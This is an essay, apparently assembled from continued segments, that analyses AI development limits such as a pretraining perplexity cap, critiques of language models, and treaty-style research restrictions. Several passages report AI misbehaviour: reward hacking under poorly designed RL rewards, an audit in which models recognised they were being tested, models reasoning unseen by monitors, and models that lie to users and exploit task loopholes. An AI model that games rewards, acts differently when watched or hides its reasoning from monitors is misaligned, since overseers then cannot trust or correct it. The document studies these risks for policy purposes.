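A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, or a perplexity of 2.7. At a loss of 0.76, perplexity is 2.1, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better algorithms reduce loss just as extra compute does, so a limit on perplexity would also apply to a developer that found a way to pretrain with less compute.

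Pachocki thinks perplexity gives a better warning than benchmarks, which models soon master. In his account for OpenAI, important abilities appeared as perplexity fell, although nobody could predict which ones would appear at which level. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when the loss reached about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. Labs that adopted his proposal would stop at an agreed limit until they achieved a specific advance in monitoring AI behaviour.

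Altman and Brockman also want common limits because a lab that acts alone may fall behind. They write that in September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models while it improved safety and security, at "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Comparing labs would take some work because each uses its own test data and its own way of dividing text into tokens. But thezvi reports that Microsoft has published a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set. Direct comparison is therefore possible when companies cooperate.

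Kaplan responded on December 4. He welcomed the figures and regards loss as a useful research tool, but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that a capped lab would apply very intensive RL to smaller, cheaper pretrained models. It might even move some next-token prediction into the RL stage, where a limit on pretraining would not apply. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes another of Kaplan's concerns, that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

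Kaplan also thinks that more RL could make models less safe. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its developers wanted. He compared four Claude models in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, with the other two in between. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. The comparison also does not test the same pretrained model with different amounts of RL, so it cannot show that heavier RL would make a small model worse.

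Labs could also get around a perplexity limit by making their scores look worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the size of parameter updates shrinks at the end of pretraining, which can raise the loss without making the finished model less useful. Customers do not pay for low perplexity, so a lab would lose almost nothing by doing this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the more extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some tokens in the test. Auditors would notice that trick but might struggle to tell a subtler one from a legitimate change in training.

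OpenAI had already conceded part of Kaplan's argument. Pachocki acknowledged that written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Altman and Brockman also want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan's best example is that a loss limit would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. This is a strong objection to a limit on loss alone, but a much weaker one to the combination OpenAI proposed.

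Larsen and colleagues suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for RL to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support a perplexity limit because it would slow development somewhat and give the industry a standard to build on. They are more worried that labs would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. A company could then catch up very quickly when the limit ended, and a rival could steal the methods in the meantime. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well as training runs.

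There is also a safety argument for limiting pretraining in particular. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which gives human and automated monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitors to improve along with the models. He and Pachocki disagree about whether a strong pretrained model that can reason unseen is more dangerous than a weaker one that has had more intensive RL.

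Kaplan's prediction that labs would respond to a perplexity limit by doing more RL is untested, because no lab has operated under such a limit. It is plausible because labs already turned to RL when larger pretraining runs became less rewarding, and they now have the staff and software to do more of it. To keep labs from avoiding the limit this way, he would also track the general capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Labs could also avoid a limit on text prediction alone by building world models that predict video, but they would probably expand RL first because they could apply it to models that already work and sell.

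### Researchers who wanted to do something else

A lab can reassign chips to another model within a week, but a researcher who wants to pursue a different line of research may have to leave. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. According to TechBriefly's summary of the report, managers refused or reduced funding requests from researchers working on projects other than language models. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E were short of resources, and the company had closed several other non-language projects in a reorganisation.

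Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who led the development of o1, left OpenAI in January after nearly seven years. He told colleagues he wanted to explore kinds of research that were "hard to do at OpenAI". That fits the Financial Times account, although he did not say in his statement that he had been denied compute he requested or that he was giving up on language models. Two other departures in the same report are weaker evidence. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, joined Anthropic, another developer of language models. The economist Tom Cunningham had complained of a conflict between rigorous analysis and promoting the company.

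Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the Financial Times that the company remained committed to long-term foundational research, and that putting research into products improved its science by giving researchers faster feedback. But Brockman has said that a hard limit on compute forced the company to choose, because it could not fully support even its only two top priorities, a personal assistant and an agent that can solve difficult problems at work. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* reports that the company moved compute from Sora to its reasoning models.

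This kind of scarcity made OpenAI concentrate on language models, much as Lin Junyang described at Alibaba. When chips are short, a product with more than 800 million weekly users has a stronger claim on them than a speculative project. If a cap on language models kept OpenAI from using all its chips productively on them, researchers with other ideas would have a better chance of getting some. The cap would have to be much broader and longer-lasting than the limit on Astra, which left OpenAI free to use the chips on its other language models.

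### Companies pursuing other routes

Several prominent researchers have raised enough money to pursue alternative routes at companies outside the large labs. Transformer describes the funding and motives of the three largest in its survey.

| Company | Beginnings | Money raised in 2026 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li co-founded it in 2024 | $1 billion, at a reported valuation of $5 billion | AI needs a deeper understanding of the physical world than video generators have |
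| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun launched it after leaving Meta in 2025 | Over $1 billion | Larger language models will not be enough for human-level AI |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind until 2026 | Over $1 billion | RL should be able to produce intelligence from experience, without human data |

Odyssey, which also builds world models, has raised another $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. These are large sums for companies with few or no products. AMI Labs raised its money without plans to earn revenue, and Ineffable Intelligence probably won't have a product for some time. But the four companies' combined $3.3 billion is about a sixth of OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025, so most of the industry's money was still going to language models.

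Government limits on compute did not push these founders towards other approaches. The three largest companies had raised their money by the end of April 2026, before OpenAI's July restrictions and well before the debate about perplexity. Their founders mainly give scientific reasons. LeCun had argued for decades for systems that learn an abstract model of the world, and Silver is continuing his DeepMind work on learning without human examples. Silver wrote that language models and other forms of AI were "in good hands" without him.

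Large labs also fund some of this work themselves. Google DeepMind announced plans for large generative world models at the start of 2025, and Meta later hired Tim Brooks, who had been leading that effort. OpenAI refused to fund some non-language projects but is evidently still interested in what might replace the transformer. It recently recruited Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the original transformer paper, to study new model designs.

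These companies are the comparison group for judging the effects of the chip controls on China. The comparison is imperfect because American investors can put a billion dollars into a company without revenue more easily than most Chinese investors can. Compute was also scarce for Western researchers, including those at OpenAI. A start-up with a billion dollars has far fewer chips than OpenAI, so founders who leave a large lab can choose what to research but still face a shortage of compute.

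## How strong is the case that language models are the wrong path?

Yann LeCun, the chairman of AMI Labs, thinks language models will never lead to human-level AI, and several senior Chinese scientists have similar doubts. If they are right, a government that obstructs a rival's language models may be interrupting a mistake. But critics who call language models the wrong path can mean quite different things:

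- Language models will soon stop improving.
- They will keep improving at many tasks but never acquire some ability that general AI needs.
- They could reach general AI, but another route would get there sooner or at lower cost.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, wrote in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that he expected language models to "plateau" before they could transform the world. In June 2026 he added a note regretting that word. He pointed out that each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the last, but chess engines are not going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. Byrnes has withheld his full reasons because he thinks they could help someone build dangerous AI sooner, so outsiders can't check the most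 important part of his case.

### Will language models stop improving?

The usual reason to expect a plateau is that developers will run out of good text. Silver and Sutton (2025) wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI had already used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon would. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat up to GPT-5.2, which is consistent with a shortage, but it fell steeply in 2026. RL had kept improving models while the loss was nearly flat, so even a real shortage of text would not have stopped progress.

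LeCun has given another reason, which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, repeat with him as a co-author. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

Longer reasoning helps models solve harder problems, even though errors would compound if models could not correct them. With an error rate of one in a thousand per token and no corrections, a 500-token answer would be right about 61% of the time, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning would almost never be right. But reasoning models often detect that an approach has failed and try another. A model that repaired 99% of its errors would be right about 61% of the time over 50,000 tokens. Long tasks are still harder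 than short ones, but developers can keep lowering the rate of unrepaired errors.

### LeCun's argument from the physical world

LeCun's best-known argument compares a language model with a small child. A model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or up to 9 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has received about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes of visual data. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

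The comparison shows how much data a child receives, but not how much of that data is needed for intelligence. People who are blind from birth receive none of the visual data, yet still learn to reason. LeCun himself believes that much of the detail in a scene is noise that a good learner should ignore. Leading developers train their models on images and other data as well as text.

His argument about planning is more persuasive. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that an AI agent that cannot predict the results of its actions chooses them badly and might be dangerous. World models are meant to make such predictions. LeCun thinks a language model only writes text that sounds like a good plan. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI* describes a user asking whether to walk to a car wash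 100 metres away. Many models recommended walking because it was close, even though the car had to get there too.

Predicting video does not automatically solve this problem. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that he had worked on it for over 15 years and essentially failed for the first ten because he was trying to predict every pixel. If someone lets go of a pen balanced on a hand, it will fall, but nobody can say in which direction. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract description of the next state that leaves out such details. LeWorldModel, a JEPA system from March 2026 with only 15 million parameters, succeeded in 96% of attempts at simple control tasks such as Push-T, in which a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. It also planned up to 50 times as fast as existing methods, according to 鉅亨網.

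Robots provide some evidence for LeCun's view. In a 2025 test of seven vision-language-action models, which are language models extended to control robots, success rates dropped considerably when researchers changed the lighting or the camera angle. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that nobody had built a fully self-driving car, although a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice.

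However, the alternatives have trouble with the physical world too. Waymo's self-driving cars learn from experience, but according to Transformer they have needed more than 200 million miles of driving, plus billions of simulated miles, and still sometimes drive in circles. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes current world models as promising for short-term prediction and planning but limited over longer periods. No approach has yet clearly provided what LeCun says language models lack.

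General AI may not need to do physical tasks such as driving or washing dishes, so LeCun's argument matters for it only if intellectual work also depends on internal simulation. The evidence on whether language models can simulate the world internally is mixed. The model trained on Othello moves formed a picture of the board, but a model that gave almost perfect driving directions in New York had an internal map full of impossible routes, according to Transformer. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) cites experiments in which models did reasonably well in simple worlds but much worse as the worlds became more complex.

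### Can a language model learn from experience?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects more to how language models learn than to what they learn. In a 2025 interview with Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*, he said that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. A model that only imitates has no goal, so nothing in an ordinary conversation shows whether its answer was right, and it cannot learn from the result.

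Patel replied that RL already gives language models goals, such as solving a mathematical problem, and asked why developers couldn't use these models as a foundation for learning from experience. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to discover how the physical world behaves. He accepted that developers could in principle start with human knowledge, but said that in practice they had always become too attached to it. In an earlier paper, he and Silver were more hopeful about combining human knowledge with experience. They suggested that the shift to experience might already have begun for language models, and gave the example of AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through RL.

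Sutton's other objection is that a language model stops learning when its training ends. As he points out in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, its weights never change while people use it. Continuing to train a network can make it lose old knowledge as it learns something new, a problem called "catastrophic forgetting". Sutton thinks this can be solved, and has co-founded a start-up, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

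Byrnes made a related argument in an early 2026 interview with Liron, the host of the podcast Doom Debates. Over thousands of years, humans invented language, science and a global economy without anyone giving them training data. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models in a sealed box could do the same, even with a virtual world to explore. A model might invent a new mathematical concept, but it would have to keep the concept in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can read at once. He doesn't think the model could spend months building on that concept unless the knowledge entered its weights. Liron suggested having another program take notes on the model's work and retrain it every few days.

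Researchers have made some progress with the notes. *MetaExp* (2026) trained a language model to turn feedback into reusable written skills. After 40 tasks, the model had stored substantially fewer skills than the comparison model, but they were longer and included more detail about when to use them and how to check the result. But *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls current ways of managing such experience "relatively underdeveloped". Written skills let a model benefit from earlier work, but it still has to reread them each time. This falls far short of what Byrnes asks for, although nobody could run his sealed-box test.

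### Old predictions and new mathematics

In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues at CSET wrote that language models lack a mechanism for reasoning. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to settle this conjecture, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI links its breakthroughs in mathematics to its falling pretraining loss, so they are attributable to language models rather than an alternative approach.

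The claim that language models do not truly reason can help a government decide whether a rival is wasting its money only if it implies that the models will fail at some task. It no longer implies this if a critic applies it even to a model that writes out steps, checks them and reaches a correct proof.

| Prediction | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: errors multiply, so long outputs go wrong | 2024 | Wrong about long reasoning in mathematics, though long tasks are still less reliable |
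| Hannas and colleagues: language models lack a mechanism for reasoning | January 2025 | Wrong as a forecast of what they could do |
| Silver and Sutton: human data will run short and experience will drive progress | April 2025 | Right about the importance of RL, but pretraining also sped up in 2026 |
| Sutton: language models cannot generate new knowledge through experience | June 2025 | They have produced new mathematics, but do not go on learning in use |
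| LeCun: the need for a new approach will be obvious to everyone | 2026, for early 2027 | Not yet due, but the large labs still concentrate on language models |

Sutton's prediction, from NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), is hard to judge because it depends on what counts as experience. If trial and error in reinforcement learning counts, the new mathematics refutes the prediction.

LeCun and Sutton can both explain the proofs because they treat mathematics as an exception. LeCun also exempts coding, since much of the reasoning in both fields consists of manipulating symbols. Sutton made his distinction before the 2026 results, so he did not invent it to explain them. Still, the exceptions cover a large part of intellectual work, including much of AI research.

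Some critics now argue that language models lack an ability needed for scientific discovery. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that they cannot make the kind of creative leap Einstein made from experience to a new principle, and that AI needs a simulated body to develop physical intuition. *Abduction Without a Body* (2026) replies that a single documented leap without a body would refute the claim that it is impossible. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* describes how Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations for gravity by a different, largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory.

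*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that sustained success in science would show that sophisticated reasoning does not require an explicit world model. The new proofs are good evidence of this in mathematics, but weaker evidence in sciences where researchers must also choose experiments and interpret messy results.

### How quickly could another approach catch up?

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander answered the critics on their own terms in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Suppose general AI does need a new approach as important as the transformer. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, if the last such advance came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

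P = *t* / (*t* + *a*)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Modern deep learning began about 16 years ago, which gives a 25% chance of a comparable advance within about five years. Alexander expects a shorter wait because there are now far more AI researchers and AI is beginning to help them. This method is crude, and its results depend on which past discoveries count as important. But it shows that needing a new approach is a poor reason to assume that general AI is far away.

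Alexander also expects a new approach to grow quickly. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they have now built the data centres. If language models stopped improving, the large labs would test the alternatives they already knew about and give the best one enough chips within months.

The critics' own accounts suggest that developing an alternative could take longer. LeCun said at Brown that, at best, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI. More chips would not remove every obstacle, because robots gather data only as fast as their owners can operate them, and some start-ups pay people to film their housework with head-mounted cameras. Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, add that simulations cannot replace real-world experience, because the world is vastly more complex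 than any simulation. But Byrnes thinks a better algorithm might need little scaling, perhaps no more than GPT-4 received and possibly much less.

This disagreement matters to a restricted developer because chip controls also limit alternatives to language models that need a lot of compute. Suppose a Chinese institute discovered a better approach that needed as much compute as today's language models. The institute would face the same chip shortage as Moonshot, and an American lab that learned of the discovery could scale it up first.

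Chip controls would matter much less if the new approach were as efficient as the brain, which Byrnes estimates performs fewer operations a second than a single good GPU. A system that learned for 20 years at the speed of one H100, about 10^15 operations a second, would use roughly 6 × 10^23 operations, about a sixteenth of the EU's threshold. The 750 H100s allowed under the November 2026 rule could perform them in ten days if developers could divide the work evenly among the chips. But nobody yet knows how to build such a system, and finding out how could use far more compute than the final training run.

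### What a policymaker can reasonably believe

A plateau in the next few years looks unlikely, perhaps a one-in-ten chance, because both pretraining and RL were still bringing large gains in 2026. Whether language models can acquire every ability that general AI needs is much less certain. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to Transformer. Developers may be able to add those ideas to language models, as they added RL, in which case language models would not be the wrong path. If that works in about half of such cases, the chance that language models are a dead end is around one in four, though this is only a rough judgement. The chance that a separate route will reach general AI first by 2030 is even lower, given LeCun's own timetable. If language models did prove a dead end, a rival that had backed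 them could still use its chips, data centres and many of its engineers for whatever came next.

The one-in-four estimate would be lower if a language model kept improving at the same job for months by updating its weights, or if a robot built on a language model could cope with unfamiliar homes. Byrnes suggested an easier test. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing an unusual programming language and kept it off the internet, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would be worse at using it than he is.

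The estimate should rise if pretraining loss keeps falling but models keep making the same basic mistakes. In July 2026, *The LLM Revolution, Part 2* listed their limitations, including poor reliability and occasional invented facts, and used how quickly these disappear to gauge how soon more dangerous AI might arrive. A world model that beat a language model at intellectual work with similar compute would be stronger evidence. LeCun's forecast for early 2027 will also be easy to check, because large labs that agreed with him would start moving a substantial share of their compute away from language models.

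## Could limits on language models bring a riskier kind of AI sooner?

In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, called for a pause in training the largest AI models. Steven Byrnes also wants dangerous AI to arrive later, but he thought this pause would probably make it arrive sooner. He expects general AI to come from an approach other than language models, and he worried that a pause would push more people to look for it.

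### Byrnes's argument against a pause

Byrnes made the argument in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He writes about "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world, which for this purpose is much the same as general AI. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Language models will never become transformative AI, however large developers make them.
2. Transformative AI therefore needs a better learning algorithm, and once somebody finds one, it may need little scaling.
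3. Scaling and the search for better algorithms compete for the same money and researchers.
4. A pause on the largest training runs leaves more of both for the search.
5. The pause therefore brings transformative AI sooner, when researchers have had less time to learn how to control it.

Byrnes divides possible forms of transformative AI into six classes, and his view of a pause depends on which class turns out to matter.

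| Class | Kind of AI | How likely Byrnes thinks it is | His verdict on a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Language models | Unlikely | Probably good |
| C | A broader class that includes many designs nobody has thought of yet | Unlikely, though he hesitates to rule it out | Maybe good |
| D, E and F | Everything else, including AI that learns as the brain does | Most likely, especially E, the brain-like class | Probably counterproductive |

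Someone who expects general AI to come from language models therefore has no reason, on this argument, to oppose a pause.

The claim that scaling competes with the search for algorithms is the least certain part of the argument. Byrnes called it a guess, and in the comments under his post he listed considerations on both sides. During a pause, giant training runs would no longer distract researchers. Reaching the frontier would also cost less, so more small teams could compete on the quality of their algorithms. On the other hand, researchers would have worse AI assistants, companies would have less profit to reinvest, and some discoveries may come only from very large runs. He concluded that a pause would probably speed up algorithmic progress, but said he was not very confident.

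Even if a pause speeds up algorithmic progress, it backfires only if some researchers switch from language models, which Byrnes considers a dead end, to the approach that works. Researchers with spare time might instead look for ways to train language models with less compute. There has been little sign of a switch under the restrictions so far, since OpenAI moved its chips from Astra to other models and Chinese companies kept building language models through four years of chip controls. But those restrictions left the companies free to work on language models, so a broad and lasting cap might have a different effect.

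### An AI that needs very little compute

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that the next approach could produce an AI as capable as a person that runs on a single gaming GPU, and that training it would take about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year on about 25,000 A100s for roughly 95 days. A thousandth of that is 25 A100s, or about eight H100s, for the same three months. A developer with 54 H100s could finish in two weeks.

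If Byrnes is right, controls on large data centres would do little once the method became known. He expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. He also expects little warning, because getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less, and no more than about two years in all. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, estimates that the same step takes millions of person-years.

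Byrnes thinks public campaigns against AI may even help the people he worries about most, researchers trying to replace language models. Because the campaigns focus on language models, these researchers can claim to be on the same side. He says nearly everyone he can think of in this kind of research already presents it as good for safety, using words such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He believes most of them are sincere but mistaken, and that they will also convince regulators.

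The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The brain shows that some learning algorithm can produce science and technology without copying trillions of words. Experiments confirm that different algorithms can need very different amounts of compute, although the largest gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs and transformers was 29-fold, far short of a thousandfold. Byrnes's remarks about how researchers describe their work rest on a few examples, though they could be checked against grant applications and papers. He does not show that a campaign against language models has ever brought such a researcher more money.

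The estimates of compute and speed depend almost entirely on his view of the brain. He thinks the whole cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm, and that this algorithm must be fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome. He admits that nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of theories, and the simulations based on them are toy models with no practical use. Even if the algorithm is simple, evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it, and researchers may need many expensive experiments to find it again. The thousandfold figure is therefore better treated as a possibility policymakers should prepare for than as a forecast.

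### Are the alternatives more dangerous?

A related worry is that researchers who can no longer work on large language models will turn to less-studied systems that are harder for governments to monitor. Monitoring would be harder if the new approach needed only a few chips, because nobody could spot the project from its electricity use or purchases. This applies much less to world models, which need a lot of compute and data.

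Such a system's thinking may also be harder to monitor. Monitors can read the steps a reasoning model writes out, but a system that plans with abstract representations, as LeCun's JEPA does, produces no equivalent text. Byrnes adds that tests are less informative for an AI that keeps learning, because it may fail to understand something during the test and work it out later.

Byrnes also thinks brain-like AI would be more likely to pursue goals that its developers did not intend. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, whereas he expects brain-like AI to learn mainly through reinforcement learning (RL). He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which started from scratch and had to work its way up to human skill. In his view, more RL generally makes an AI less safe. One commenter asked why an unknown algorithm shouldn't be easier to control.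 Byrnes replied that he was comparing language models with AI in which RL plays a much more central part, not with a completely unknown algorithm.

That contrast was sharper in 2023 than it is now. Labs have since made RL a large part of how they train language models, and Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would lead them to use even more of it. Such a limit could therefore create some of the risk that Byrnes fears, even if labs kept building language models.

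Language models are risky too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that deep learning tends to produce AI with the wrong goals. Nobody can adjust a model's parameters by hand to give it a particular aim. They point out that current models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts. Byrnes does not strongly disagree, writing that he would be only "slightly less concerned" if he thought language models were enough for transformative AI.

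Supporters of other routes argue that their systems would be safer. LeCun thinks an agent that can predict the results of its actions would be safer than a language model, and Zhu Songchun wants to build values in from the start. Nobody can test these claims properly until an alternative system can do a wide range of intellectual work. For now, there is a reasonable case that a small RL-based system would be riskier than a language model of similar ability, but there is hardly any evidence about the other routes.

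### Language models as research tools

Any assessment of Byrnes's argument also has to account for the help language models now give AI researchers. When he wrote it, he used GPT-4 only to correct typing and grammar mistakes. OpenAI has since measured how much research its coding agents can do unaided.

| Research work at OpenAI | Estimated share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March |
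| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35%, up from 13% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents also completed 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

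If agents like these speed up research on every route, a limit that delays the next generation of language models also delays the search for their replacement. Suppose that five in every 100 AI researchers work on alternative routes, and that a year's improvement in agents would make each of them 50% more productive. A one-year pause would prevent that gain, and another 2.5 researchers in every 100 would have to move to alternative routes to make up for it. If agents would have improved as much again in a second year, more than six in every 100 would have to move in total to make up for a two-year pause. Those are small shares of the field, but the number of researchers on alternative routes would have to more than double in two years.

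Byrnes replies that he expects language models to remain ordinary aids to productivity, like Google or PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks. OpenAI's report partly supports him. Its pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said their main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. OpenAI's earlier report found that agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

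The figures on completed tasks may also overstate scientific progress. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, and more activity does not necessarily mean faster progress. In a survey, the typical researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents for three months, but researchers might also give up a great deal to keep other tools such as PyTorch or the internet.

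Still, comparing language models with ordinary tools looks increasingly strained. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argued that the missing algorithm could be simple and still take a long time to find, like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found by 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. AI has since settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, including the unit distance conjecture. A new learning algorithm may be harder to recognise than a valid proof, but Byrnes expects researchers to find it by experimenting with small models, and agents can run these experiments quickly and cheaply. If he is right about how little compute the search needs, language models may be especially good at helping with it.

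How much a limit slows the search for alternatives depends on what the limit covers. A pause on training leaves existing agents in use, and developers could run more of them on the chips that the pause frees. The search might then speed up for a while, even without better agents. A rule that also limited the use of agents for AI research would prevent this. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would need such controls once AI can do much of the work of AI development, but they expect these controls to be more intrusive than limits on training.

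### What would happen to the money?

A pause might also reduce investment in AI of every kind. The start-ups pursuing other approaches raised billions in 2026, when large revenues from language models made AI in general look like a good investment. If a pause ended that enthusiasm, companies with no products could be among the first to run out of money. But investors who could no longer back larger language models might fund other approaches instead.

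Byrnes would expect a fall in investment to matter less for the approach he fears, because a few researchers with cheap chips could continue working on it. But they would still need salaries, which a university or company that had lost interest in AI might not pay.

Byrnes's view of language models also gives a reason to welcome their commercial success. Imagine that the economy consists of 26 tasks, and that language models can eventually do the 17 easiest. A company with a riskier and more general approach would then have to compete with cheap, established products on those 17 tasks, and would have only nine to itself. Byrnes expects a new approach to struggle for money and attention until it can do things that language models can't. A pause on training would not remove this obstacle, because existing models would stay on sale, but it would stop language models from taking over more tasks.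 Their success could also bring the riskier approach sooner, because it attracts students and investors to AI, and some of them end up working on alternatives.

Byrnes's argument is a reason to design a pause carefully, but a weak reason to reject one. If there is about a one-in-four chance that language models are a dead end, and an even chance that a pause would then speed up the search for something else, the risk that a pause leads to another kind of AI sooner is about one in eight. These are rough judgements, and someone who thinks brain-like AI would be far more dangerous than language models could reasonably give that risk more weight.

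### Restricting research as well as compute

Governments could try to close the gap by limiting research too. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development everywhere. They leave open which levers besides compute and security could help control that development. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Barnett also compiled the catalogue of pretraining methods, which suggested that compute caps alone would do little to slow algorithmic progress.

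Later that year, the two of them and other MIRI researchers drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both. The limits on compute work as follows:

- Developers may train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, they need approval, and inspectors check that they use only approved methods.
- Nobody may use more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
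- Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.

These limits would not reliably catch the project that Byrnes describes. A thousandth of GPT-4's training run is probably a few times 10^22 operations, so the developer would need approval. But the developer could start without requesting it, and eight H100s are half the number that would trigger an inspection.

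Scher and colleagues recognise that if better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, the smallest group of chips that inspectors have to watch shrinks just as fast, from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. A sudden advance could be worse, and they expect approaches other than deep learning to need much less compute. They therefore want to restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training methods that avoid monitoring. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific uses would remain unrestricted.

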